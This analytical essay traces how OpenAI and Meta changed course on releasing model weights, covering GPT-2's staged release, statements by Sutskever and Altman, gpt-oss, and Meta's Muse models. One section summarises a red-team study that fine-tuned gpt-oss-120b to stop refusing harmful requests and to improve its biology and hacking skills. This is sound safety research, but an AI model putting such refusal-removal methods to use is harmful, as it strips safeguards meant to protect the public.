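In its February 2019 announcement, OpenAI gave misuse as its reason for withholding the model and did not mention AGI or a sudden leap in capability. It said GPT-2 might be an early sign of safety and security concerns "which we expect may grow over time". This wording suggests a gradual increase in danger.

On the day of the announcement, Brundage, Clark and their colleague Amanda Askell recorded episode 54 of the podcast run by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In it, Brundage called the usual division between short-term and long-term AI concerns "antiquated". He thought it rested on an overconfident belief that AI would be unimportant until it suddenly became hugely important, and he saw growing evidence that "we're in a more sort of gradual world".

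He spoke only for himself and was not explaining the GPT-2 decision, but his remark is still the best piece of evidence in the dispute. He made it six years before the dispute began, and it shows that at least one person responsible for the release had already rejected the view that OpenAI later said the release was based on.

OpenAI's 2025 account is right that GPT-2's release was partly a rehearsal. In February 2019 the company hoped that other researchers would treat its experiment as a case study. Brundage told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI wanted to make attention to misuse an explicit norm at AI laboratories. Clark compared the announcement to a lawnmower manufacturer telling the press that its new mower sometimes leaks a little oil. The aim was to improve public discussion of a problem that journalists thought too few people covered.

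But a developer that expects no sudden jump in capability still has good reason to rehearse. If models steadily become more capable and more dangerous, it makes sense to work out procedures on a fairly weak one. Clark recalled in 2024 that the team had GPT-2's successors in mind because capability was rising steadily with size. His recollection fits this explanation better than the one OpenAI gave in 2025.

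Brundage overstated his case too. In February, OpenAI promised to discuss its strategy again in six months, but it did not announce a series of releases. It announced that plan only in its May update, which lists Brundage as the first author. His description is largely accurate from then on. When it decided to publish the 355-million-parameter version, the company considered how easily different people could use it, how soon others might replicate it, how much demand there was for beneficial uses, and what misuse it had seen or could infer. By August, OpenAI considered staged release a likely foundation for publishing such models responsibly.

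Only a year before the dispute, OpenAI had also told the story much as Brundage did. In March 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked for views on open weights. In *OpenAI’s comment to the NTIA on open model weights* (2024), the company recalled that it had been unsure whether GPT-2 would help with phishing and similar abuse, had tried a staged release, and had become confident enough to publish the full weights when it saw no significant misuse. It credited iterative deployment with great benefits across both its products and its releases of weights. It did not mention having expected AGI to arrive in one jump.

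OpenAI linked to this comment in the 2025 document, although the two accounts of GPT-2 are hard to reconcile. In one, the company was uncertain about a model, released it in steps and learned from the results. In the other, it was cautious because of a theory of progress it has since abandoned.

Some of the people who approved the decision may have privately expected a jump. Public documents cannot rule this out, and neither can Brundage's "none of it," since he was involved in the discussions but could not know every colleague's thoughts. But OpenAI was making a new claim about its own motives, and it could have supported that claim by quoting an old memo or a participant. It quoted neither, and Nolan reports that the company did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

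### What a staged release can test

Mowshowitz agreed with OpenAI that, with proper precautions, making models available was on balance helpful at the time he wrote, but he disagreed about what GPT-2 showed. In 2019, critics had demanded the full model immediately, when nobody understood what such an advance would do in public. It turned out to do "nothing", in his word, and the concerns look silly now, "but that's hindsight". He argued that iterative deployment is meant to test such concerns while the developer can still turn the model off, and that OpenAI had done this with GPT-2.

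This is a good defence of proceeding in steps, except that OpenAI could not recall the weights it published at each stage. It could only hold back the larger versions until it had studied the smaller ones. If the 355-million-parameter version had proved useful to fraudsters, OpenAI could have withheld the full model but could not have stopped the fraud.

Mowshowitz allows for this by distinguishing open from closed iterative deployment. In his view, a developer that keeps the model on its own servers can responsibly move faster because it has better options if something goes wrong.

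OpenAI's experience with GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, supports that distinction. It began offering GPT-3 through an API in June 2020, at first to a small group of users. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), with Brundage as first author, the company reported that deployment had taught it far more about misuse than research alone could have. It had prepared for political disinformation, but it also caught people using the model to advertise dubious medical products and to act out racist fantasies. It stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3.

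OpenAI had also limited the length of the model's output, because earlier propaganda campaigns had relied on people writing long misleading articles. A pilot study found that the limit had little effect on violations of the company's rules. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts drawing attention to misleading content were the greater danger.

These findings are much stronger evidence for learning through deployment than anything in the 2025 passage, and they show that Brundage had long accepted the general idea. However, OpenAI made them while it could watch how customers used the model and cut off those who abused it, so they support releasing models under supervision but don't show that OpenAI should have released GPT-2's full weights at once.

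### The burden of proof

Brundage's most serious objection was about future releases. He wrote that OpenAI seemed to be setting up a burden of proof under which "concerns are alarmist" and the company would just keep releasing products unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

OpenAI did not state a rule requiring overwhelming evidence of danger, and parts of the document point the other way. The company wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. It also said that it might restrict some future models to trusted users or controlled settings, and that anyone planning to share the weights of increasingly capable models should consider how a malicious person could modify them.

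A narrower version of Brundage's complaint still holds. OpenAI restricted access to GPT-2 before any harm had appeared, which is what it recommends elsewhere in the document. Yet it presented this well-known case as the product of an outdated theory. If an employee wanted to delay a later model, colleagues could cite GPT-2 as an example of needless worry, even though OpenAI had offered no evidence that the worry was unreasonable when it arose.

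Requiring overwhelming evidence of harm before withholding a model would also be a poor rule. In the first section's invented example, withholding was the better choice whenever the chance of harm exceeded 2%, a threshold that can be met without overwhelming evidence. Mowshowitz adds that if capabilities grow exponentially, a developer that reacts only to effects it can already observe will react too late.

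The opposite rule, requiring proof of safety before release, also has problems. In its response, MIRI argues that a company building something it thinks could cause human extinction must demonstrate that it will not. That is reasonable for a danger of that size, but GPT-2's likeliest harms were spam and fake news. The same requirement could have kept a useful model from researchers indefinitely, since nobody can show that a general-purpose text generator will never help a fraudster. The evidence a developer needs before release should depend on how bad the harm could be and whether the developer could stop it once it began.

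By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist was calling for more caution than the company had called for in 2025. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) expected AI capabilities to jump at least as much in the next few years as they had since 2023, and AI systems to play a growing part in their own development. He urged "extreme caution", wrote that developers must not scale up their systems further than their confidence in safety allows, and said that OpenAI would unilaterally hold back further scaling if necessary.

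Pachocki described a series of large advances and still wanted to deploy strong models for defence against cyberattacks, so this was not a return to the belief that AGI would come in one jump. But large advances weaken the 2025 argument, which depended on each model being a good guide to the next. Pachocki did not mention the GPT-2 decision, but he recalled that by around 2017 OpenAI had seen consistent returns from adding computing power. This is further evidence that its researchers were already used to steady progress when they withheld GPT-2 two years later.

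## OpenAI's reversals on openness: Sutskever in 2023, Altman in 2025

OpenAI introduced itself as a nonprofit on 11 December 2015. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, and Greg Brockman wrote in the announcement that OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, that it would collaborate freely with other institutions, and that "our patents (if any) will be shared with the world" (OpenAI, 2015). Sam Altman and Elon Musk were co-chairs.

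In March 2023 Sutskever said that OpenAI had been wrong to favour openness, and in January 2025 Altman said that it had shared too little.

### What OpenAI had promised

The 2015 announcement promised less than people often remember. It encouraged researchers to publish but did not commit OpenAI to publishing everything, and it did not mention weights. An early mission statement, from when OpenAI had a staff of 60, describes a similar practice of presenting papers at conferences and giving away software tools.

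OpenAI's promise about patents was firmer, and it has since narrowed it. In *Our approach to patents* (2025), the company pledges to use its patents only defensively, with exceptions for anyone who brings a claim against OpenAI or harms it or its users.

Sutskever had privately expected OpenAI to become less open. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the announcement, he wrote to Musk about an essay that criticised OpenAI's plan. The essay considered a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system improves itself very suddenly. It argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind. In the email, which Internal Tech Emails reproduces, Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from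 AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". VentureBeat quotes his next words, that sharing everything was still right in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes".

Musk answered "Yup", according to OpenAI, which published the exchange to rebut his lawsuit. The case reached a jury in Oakland in 2026. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jurors that no record existed of anyone promising Musk that the company would open-source everything (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Robertson, who covered the cross-examination, reports that Savitt confronted Musk with the "yup" and with other emails in which he seemed comfortable discussing what to keep closed. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict therefore doesn't settle what OpenAI had promised.

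Savitt's claim fits the wording of the 2015 announcement. But people who joined OpenAI or praised it because of that announcement could not have known that its research director saw openness as temporary and partly as a way to recruit.

### "Flat out, we were wrong"

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a 98-page technical report that gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method. The report cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as the reason. OpenAI had already withheld GPT-3's weights, so few people expected to download GPT-4, but withholding these details was new. *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023) collected the reactions, including several suggestions that the company call itself ClosedAI.

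The next day The Verge published Vincent's interview with Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, under the title *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*. Vincent asked why the company had changed its approach. "We were wrong," Sutskever said. "Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that if you believed AI would at some point become "extremely, unbelievably potent", it made no sense to open-source it.

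Sutskever gave two reasons for keeping GPT-4's details secret. The first was competition, since the model had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to build and many other companies wanted to do the same. The second was safety. He said that models were becoming more powerful and that at some point it would be quite easy to cause a great deal of harm with them, but that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side".

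He then made a forecast. Within a few years, he expected, the folly of open-sourcing AI would be "completely obvious to everyone".

Sutskever cited no test result or case of misuse. He relied on much the same premise about future AI that OpenAI had held in 2015, when it wrote in its announcement that it was hard to imagine how much damage human-level AI could do if people built or used it incorrectly. By 2023 the company had a valuable product, paying customers and rivals close behind. It also had much stronger models, which made the old worry more pressing. His 2016 email suggests that he already expected OpenAI to become less open, so "we were wrong" describes a change in OpenAI's public position better than a change in his own beliefs.

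The argument that openness is dangerous also applies better to model weights than to the information OpenAI withheld in March 2023. A developer can describe its training data in general terms without giving anyone a working model. Ben Schmidt of the company Nomic AI told Vincent that people need to know what a model learned from to judge where it will fail, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car trained without snow. Sutskever said that training data "is technology", which is an argument about competitors rather than danger. Vincent also raised the possibility that OpenAI feared copyright claims, and Sutskever did not reply when asked whether the data included pirated material.

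He conceded there was "merit" in the claim that openness helps people develop safeguards, and said it would be good if more people studied the models. OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for that purpose. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for secrecy but worried about the centralisation of power. She said individual companies shouldn't be making these decisions.

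Altman agreed with Sutskever at the time. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay dated 24 February, Altman (2023) wrote that OpenAI had been wrong in its original thinking about openness. It no longer thought it should release everything and was trying to work out how to safely share its systems and their benefits. He still expected OpenAI to open-source some things, and the essay listed open-sourcing among the ways OpenAI wanted to promote wider use of AI.

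### Sutskever's threshold

Sutskever explained his position more carefully in a talk at Stanford University. Stanford eCorner published a clip of the talk, *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI*, on 26 April 2023. In it, he grants that openness prevents "concentration of power in the hands of those who are building the AI". He says that if only a few companies controlled a very powerful technology, people might reasonably find that undesirable and want anyone to be able to use it.

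He contrasted this with a hypothetical, much stronger AI that could create a biological research laboratory at a user's request, doing the paperwork, renting the space, hiring the technicians and collecting the results on its own. He thought that releasing models would become "obviously irresponsible" at some level of capability, though people could debate where that level was. Below it, he said, "open sourcing is a great thing".

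The interviewer asked whether OpenAI had closed its models for this reason or because the company needed money from Microsoft and others. Sutskever replied that capability was "still not that high" and that the field was in a "competitive phase". He said safety would later become the obvious reason for keeping models closed.

Sutskever's view was more moderate than "flat out, we were wrong" suggests. By his account, the models of 2023 were not yet dangerous enough for safety to be the main reason to close them, so his safety argument only gave OpenAI a reason to prepare for closing later ones. Someone could have accepted everything he said about future AI and still asked for GPT-4's weights.

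His threshold also doesn't address his point about power. Who controls an AI system matters more as it becomes more capable, so greater capability strengthens both the case for openness based on power and the case against it based on misuse. He evidently thought the danger of misuse would outweigh the concern about power at high levels of capability, but he gave no argument for that in the clip.

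### How the forecast has fared

Sutskever's forecast, as he worded it, was wrong. By December 2026, nearly four years later, it was not obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise. OpenAI had published two open-weight models in 2025. On 3 November 2026 the programmer Willison (2025) listed a new post on his site about running Qwen 3.8 27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a laptop.

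But part of what he expected has happened. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reports that its model Astra had reached the level of cybersecurity capability the company calls Critical. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level, and the company required stronger safeguards for it. Given suitable tools and access, it can find previously unknown security flaws and work out attacks on many well-defended systems without human direction. This is close to the independent work in Sutskever's laboratory example, although in a different field.

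Governments had also begun to treat the release of the strongest models as a matter of national security. *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in June at the request of the US government, which feared misuse, and launched it in July. Chinese authorities had met leading technology companies to discuss restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Such a restriction only weakly supports Sutskever, because it might protect a national advantage and have little to do with public safety.

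Sutskever claimed both that open-sourcing AI would be dangerous and that developers would come to agree. They may one day agree that some models are too dangerous to publish, and Astra makes this more plausible than it was in 2023. But he was much too confident that they would reject open-sourcing AI in general. His confidence is odd because he told the Stanford audience that open release was a great thing for weaker models, and there will always be weaker models.

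### Altman's reply on Reddit

On 31 January 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders answered questions from the public on Reddit. Sherrer (2025), in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”*, reports that the much-quoted answer was a reply to a user who asked whether OpenAI would consider releasing some model weights and publishing some research.

Altman wrote that the company was discussing it. He wrote, "i personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here", and said OpenAI needed "a different open source strategy". He added that not everyone at the company shared this view and that it was "not our current highest priority". Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, wrote that OpenAI was considering releasing more models but had not made a final decision.

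Headlines mostly left out the caveats, which make Altman's statement much weaker. He was giving a personal opinion and did not promise to release a model. But less than two years earlier, he had written that OpenAI had been wrong to want to release everything, so even a personal opinion was a large change.

The biggest change in the preceding weeks was in the competition. Earlier in January, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Anyone could download R1's weights, and users could read its full reasoning. DeepSeek's app had replaced OpenAI's as the most downloaded free app in the United States. Asked whether DeepSeek had changed his plans, Altman called R1 a very good model and said that OpenAI would build better ones but "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years", according to an AFP report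 in Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025).

Altman did not name R1 as the reason for his answer about weights, but in the same session he credited it for OpenAI's decision to show users more of its models' reasoning ("credit to r1 for updating us"). The timing makes it very likely that R1 also influenced his view of open weights.

Altman cited no new safety finding. He did not say that OpenAI had found a way to stop people from removing a model's refusals, or that it now thought misuse less likely, and he did not answer Sutskever's 2023 argument about danger.

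R1 was still relevant evidence about future releases. People could now download a strong reasoning model whatever OpenAI decided, so releasing an OpenAI model of similar strength would add less risk than it would have a year earlier. Secrecy was also worth less commercially, because a rival had come close without OpenAI's weights. (There were signs that DeepSeek had used output from OpenAI's o1 model to train R1, which would mean that selling access had helped the rival.) Neither point shows that OpenAI had been wrong to withhold its models from 2020 to 2024, because nothing comparable was freely available for much of that time. Altman said that OpenAI "had been" on the wrong side, but he gave no argument about those years.

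In February 2025, Altman gave a reason for more openness based on values. He wrote that many people at OpenAI expected to give the public more control over the technology, "including open-sourcing more", and accepted that balancing safety against individual empowerment would require trade-offs. SiliconANGLE (2025), which quotes him, connects this to his fear that governments could use AI for mass surveillance. That fear resembles Sutskever's point about concentrated power, but Altman, unlike Sutskever, treated it as a reason to publish more.

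### Business reasons for an open model

On 31 March 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight reasoning model in the coming months. Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* (2025) called it the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2. OpenAI also announced that day that it had raised $40 billion.

Goldman (2025), in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*, asked people in the industry why OpenAI had changed course. Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks said that some customers would never use OpenAI's servers. For example, a bank may not want its data to leave its own machines, and a factory may need AI in equipment with no internet connection. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester Research, thought an open model would help OpenAI sell its other services to such customers. Rao added that OpenAI would lose influence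 and goodwill if it ignored developers who preferred open models. Meta was then the leading Western company in that market, though it began to move away from open models later that year.

The company also gave a political reason. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that American AI needed a balance of open and closed models to prevail over China's. He said open models would spread democratic principles, while closed ones would prevent misuse and protect America's strategic advantage. Rao thought OpenAI was "talking out of both sides", since it still called open release dangerous but wanted the benefits. This is a little unfair, because a company can coherently publish a weaker model and withhold a stronger one. Rao himself predicted that OpenAI would release a model that was big but not big enough to compete with its paid ones.

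Evidence from the Musk trial shows that competition influenced OpenAI's thinking about open models long before DeepSeek. In an email to the board on 1 October 2022, quoted by Willison (2026), Altman said he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on ordinary computers, and to do so "before Stability or someone else does", meaning Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. He thought this would discourage others from publishing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

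OpenAI did not publish that model. In 2022 Sutskever also told Mira Murati, another OpenAI executive, that his "trepidation around open source is that we're treating it as a side show", according to a column about the trial evidence, reproduced by techyes. He seems to have worried that OpenAI was not taking open source seriously enough. That fits what he said at Stanford about weaker models, but it is harder to reconcile with his statement only months later that "flat out, we were wrong".

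The 2022 email is the clearest evidence that OpenAI's leaders saw open release as a way to compete. In it, Altman proposed giving a model away, partly so that fewer other people would openly release their own.

### The delays and the release of gpt-oss

Altman postponed the model in June 2025 and again in July. He gave safety as the reason for the July delay. According to DIGITIMES, OpenAI wanted to run more tests and assess high-risk areas.

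On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published two text-only models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives their sizes as 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. The larger model runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes. Their Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone, including companies of any size, use, alter and sell them, whereas Meta's Llama licence excluded services with more than 700 million monthly users.

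The larger model came close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's paid reasoning models, on several standard tests, so Rao's guess about its strength was about right. The release fell well short of the openness that people had mocked OpenAI for abandoning in 2023. Fortune (2025) reported that the company kept its training data and methods secret, along with everything about GPT-5, the more advanced model it was about to launch.

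OpenAI called the choice between open and closed models a false one and said that the release would build AI infrastructure on "democratic rails". It also mentioned governments that cannot let their data leave the country. These reasons for wanting an open model did not establish that this one was safe to publish. OpenAI tested its safety more thoroughly than it had tested GPT-2's before announcing that model's dangers.

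### What a malicious fine-tuner could get from it

Developers had usually tested an open model by checking how often it refused harmful requests. This is a poor measure of the danger, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it, as a capable attacker would, and then measured its capabilities.

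The researchers imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialised data, and can spend more than a million dollars on computing. This attacker cannot build such a model from scratch, a task that took OpenAI 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. The researchers used OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good answers so that it gives more of them.

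They proceeded in three steps:

1. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, while its general ability stayed about the same.
2. To make a biology version, they trained it to search the web and to answer specialist questions. Because it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, they also had another model insert errors into real procedures and trained it to spot them.
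3. To make a hacking version, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

They compared the results with human experts' scores, where available, and with those of three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They also included o3, a stronger model that OpenAI kept on its own servers. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

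| Test of the fine-tuned model | Against human experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | Above their score of about 20% | Below | About equal to all three |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | Below their consensus score of 80% | One point above | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Below their score of 54% | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek |
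| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Below their score of 36.4% | Below | Clearly above all three |
| Professional hacking challenges | No score available | Below | Not compared |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | No score available | Both scored 0% without hints | Not compared |

Fine-tuning improved the biology results substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. It did little for hacking, because the original model never refused those tasks and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. That might be practical for an attacker searching published code for flaws, but not for one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

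OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in biology or hacking. The company had also asked outside experts to review the method, including the nonprofits METR and SecureBio, which test AI for dangerous abilities. The experts made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the experts marked as most urgent.

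### How much the study supports the release

Wallace and colleagues provided much better evidence than either Sutskever or Altman had offered for his view. They tested the model OpenAI meant to publish, under the conditions that matter for open weights, before the decision became irreversible. Jack Clark had regretted that OpenAI ran too few experiments of this kind on GPT-2.

OpenAI's comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to the danger from open models. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models in the same way or give them the same tools, so those models could be more dangerous than their scores suggest. Other limitations tend to make the comparison understate the danger. The training sets were small, the hacking set contained no newly discovered flaws in real software, and a determined attacker might build better tools. Most of the biology tests measured harmless skills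 that resemble dangerous ones. None measured uplift directly, by giving people the model and seeing whether they did better in a laboratory.

One of the safeguards also did little. OpenAI had roughly halved the biological material in several training datasets, a safeguard that is harder for an attacker to remove than a refusal. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose training data had no such cut. The researchers thought this might have a benefit, since an attacker who put the material back might not gain much either.

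Another difficulty is that the baseline changed during the tests. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. In SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than that model, even when the DeepSeek model could search the web. Then other companies released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI found that gpt-oss no longer significantly advanced what open models could do in biology. Its marginal risk had fallen because competitors' releases had raised the existing risk, not because gpt-oss had become safer.

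This is a reason to worry less about a single release, but not about a long series of them. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of danger. OpenAI did so by assessing whether the model reached High, and that part of its case does not depend on what DeepSeek or Alibaba had published.

Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions without safeguards appeared online after the release. OpenAI had assumed this would happen, so it does not count against the study. Their more serious complaint is that OpenAI judged its own model by its own rules, with no outside body able to overrule it. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar strength within weeks without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI's precautions could therefore limit only the risk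 added by its own release.

### Open weights at OpenAI since August 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, two models based on gpt-oss that help other companies check content against their own rules. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* used gpt-oss-120b, one of the original gpt-oss models, to measure the performance of the company's new chip.

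OpenAI has kept its leading models on its own servers. Between late September and early November 2026, it announced several versions of GPT-6 and a new image generator, all offered through its apps or API. Nearly two years after Altman wrote on Reddit about a "different open source strategy," OpenAI had released a separate line of weaker open models but had not opened its leading ones.

### Whether the two men disagreed

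Sutskever and Altman were mostly judging different things. Sutskever was arguing about future systems that could run a laboratory by themselves, and he approved of publishing weaker ones. Altman was answering a question about "some model weights" in 2025, and he accepted that openness would involve trade-offs with safety. A person could agree with both and support publishing gpt-oss, because even a skilled attacker could not make it very dangerous, while keeping Astra on servers that OpenAI controls.

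Sutskever had not said how capable a model would have to be before publishing it became irresponsible. In its 2025 study of gpt-oss, OpenAI in effect set that threshold at the point where a well-funded attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High capability. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might get there if progress continued at the same pace. They wrote that developers would then need new methods, such as ways to stop people from training a model for certain tasks, as well as better defences in society. Sutskever was wrong about how opinion would change, but OpenAI's researchers took the risk behind his forecast seriously in the same paper that supported an open release.

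Sutskever expected the case for open models to collapse within a few years, while Altman thought that events were moving towards openness and that OpenAI had been too slow to see it. Altman has not said at what level of capability he would stop releasing models openly, and his phrase "the wrong side of history" doesn't indicate one.

Both changes of position also suited the company. OpenAI had the most to lose from sharing its methods in March 2023, when it was ahead, and the most to gain from an open model in 2025, when developers were turning to DeepSeek and Meta. Sutskever openly put competition first among his reasons. Altman did not mention it in his answer about weights, although he admitted elsewhere in the same session that OpenAI's lead was shrinking. Someone with no stake in OpenAI would have had little reason on either occasion to change their mind about the dangers of openness.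 The test results the company published in August 2025 were a better reason.

In 2025, OpenAI could abandon Sutskever's policy of withholding model weights because it still controlled them. It cannot recall the gpt-oss weights, so if the models prove more dangerous than the tests indicated, the company can only decline to publish a successor.

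## Meta's move away from releasing its best models openly

For several years Meta was the best-known American company to publish the weights of its strongest language models. Its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in July 2024 that open AI would be safer than closed AI. In July 2025, six months after Altman called for more openness at OpenAI, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. The company kept its next leading model closed. In August 2026 it resumed publishing weights for some of its models, but not its best ones.

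### The case for openness in July 2024

Zuckerberg published his letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1. The largest version had 405 billion parameters and performed nearly as well as the best closed models of the time. He expected Llama to lead the industry from 2025.

His safety argument treated accidents and deliberate harm separately. He thought open models were less prone to accidents because many more people can examine them. For deliberate harm, he wanted to start with marginal risk, meaning whether a model helps an attacker more than a search engine would. He expected governments and large institutions to hold small groups in check by running similar models on far more computing power. He thought hostile states would probably steal closed weights anyway, so secrecy would mostly disadvantage America and its allies.

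Comparing a model to a search engine makes sense if the model answers questions, but much less sense if it carries out long tasks by itself, because a search engine leaves all the work to the attacker. The argument about computing power also holds only if defenders use their advantage in time.

Zuckerberg was equally frank about Meta's interests. Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he did not want to depend on another company for AI. He expected outside developers to improve Llama and make it cheaper to run. He also argued that releasing any one model would give away little, because competitors would soon match it. Meta, unlike OpenAI, did not rely on selling access to its models.

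The letter set no level of capability at which Meta would stop releasing models openly. Zuckerberg had loosely described such a limit in April 2024, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta had not committed to releasing everything and would hold a model back if a change in its abilities made release irresponsible. Meta turned this into written policy in February 2025. Sohail reported in *Meta Has Mentioned In A New Policy Document Titled ‘Frontier AI Framework’* that the company would not release a highly capable model that carried too much risk.

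### What Zuckerberg said in July 2025

In *Personal Superintelligence*, a Meta letter dated 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that the benefits of superintelligence (AI beyond human ability) should be shared as broadly as possible. He added that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He named no model or threshold. His only evidence that capabilities had changed was that Meta had begun to see "glimpses" of its systems improving themselves, and he gave no data on this.

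Bellan (2025), in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*, called the new wording significant. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, thought Meta might be preparing to scale back its openness.

Zuckerberg played down the change when he spoke to investors the same day. He said that his thinking had not particularly changed, that Meta had always kept some models to itself, and that it would keep sharing leading open ones. But he also said that some models were becoming too big for most outsiders to use, and he wondered whether publishing those would mainly help competitors, a consideration missing from the letter.

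He was right that Meta had never promised to open everything. But in a year, the emphasis had shifted from saying openness was safer to saying it might be unsafe.

### Release terms in 2026

| Date | Model | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Open weights, Llama licence |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Open weights, Llama licence |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed; Meta's own apps and a limited private API |
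| 5 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at launch |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | Open weights, Apache 2.0 licence |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | API and the coding product Muse Code; the Full version for Muse Code subscribers only |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | Open weights, Muse Model License |

*Life After Llama* described the April 2026 launch of Muse Spark as a pivot away from open weights. Muse Spark did not have open weights, but Zuckerberg promised the same day that the Muse family would include new open models, as Ars Technica reported in *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

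He repeated the promise in Meta's letter of 10 August, *The Future is for Everyone*, which said Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". By writing "resume", he conceded that Meta had stopped, which seems inconsistent with what he had told investors a year earlier. Meta released Muse Glimmer the same day. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a small model distilled from Muse, meaning that Meta trained it on the stronger model's output.

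Muse Spark Open was the larger concession. It is the open version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta states its claim for the model in the title of its announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers, but evidently not all, use the model free of charge. The much smaller Glimmer is licensed under Apache 2.0, which has no such limit.

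Three days before publishing those weights, Meta had introduced a stronger series. In *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta called the two Wonder models its most capable and offered them only on its own servers.

Meta has therefore limited open release without giving it up. The fairest short description is Chen's (2026) headline, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. Meta is less open than it was with Llama 3.1, when anyone could download its best model, but more open than OpenAI. Muse Spark Open is a version of a model that Meta first launched as a closed product, whereas OpenAI's gpt-oss models were a separate and weaker line.

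### Safety as an explanation

The strongest evidence for a safety motive concerns the first Muse Spark. Alexandr Wang, who took charge of Meta's AI work in mid-2025, told Bloomberg in June 2026 that the old open approach no longer suited the company's most advanced models. Meta had kept Muse Spark closed because early training showed elevated risks, including biological ones, according to Particle.news' summary of the interview, *Meta’s AI Chief Says Open‑Source Playbook Hit a Wall for Frontier Models*.

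Meta's testing is consistent with Wang's account. In the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (28 April 2026), the company concluded that its safeguards had reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels "for release in Meta AI", its assistant. It counted deployment safeguards towards that conclusion, so a model that passed such a test as a hosted product could still fail it as a download.

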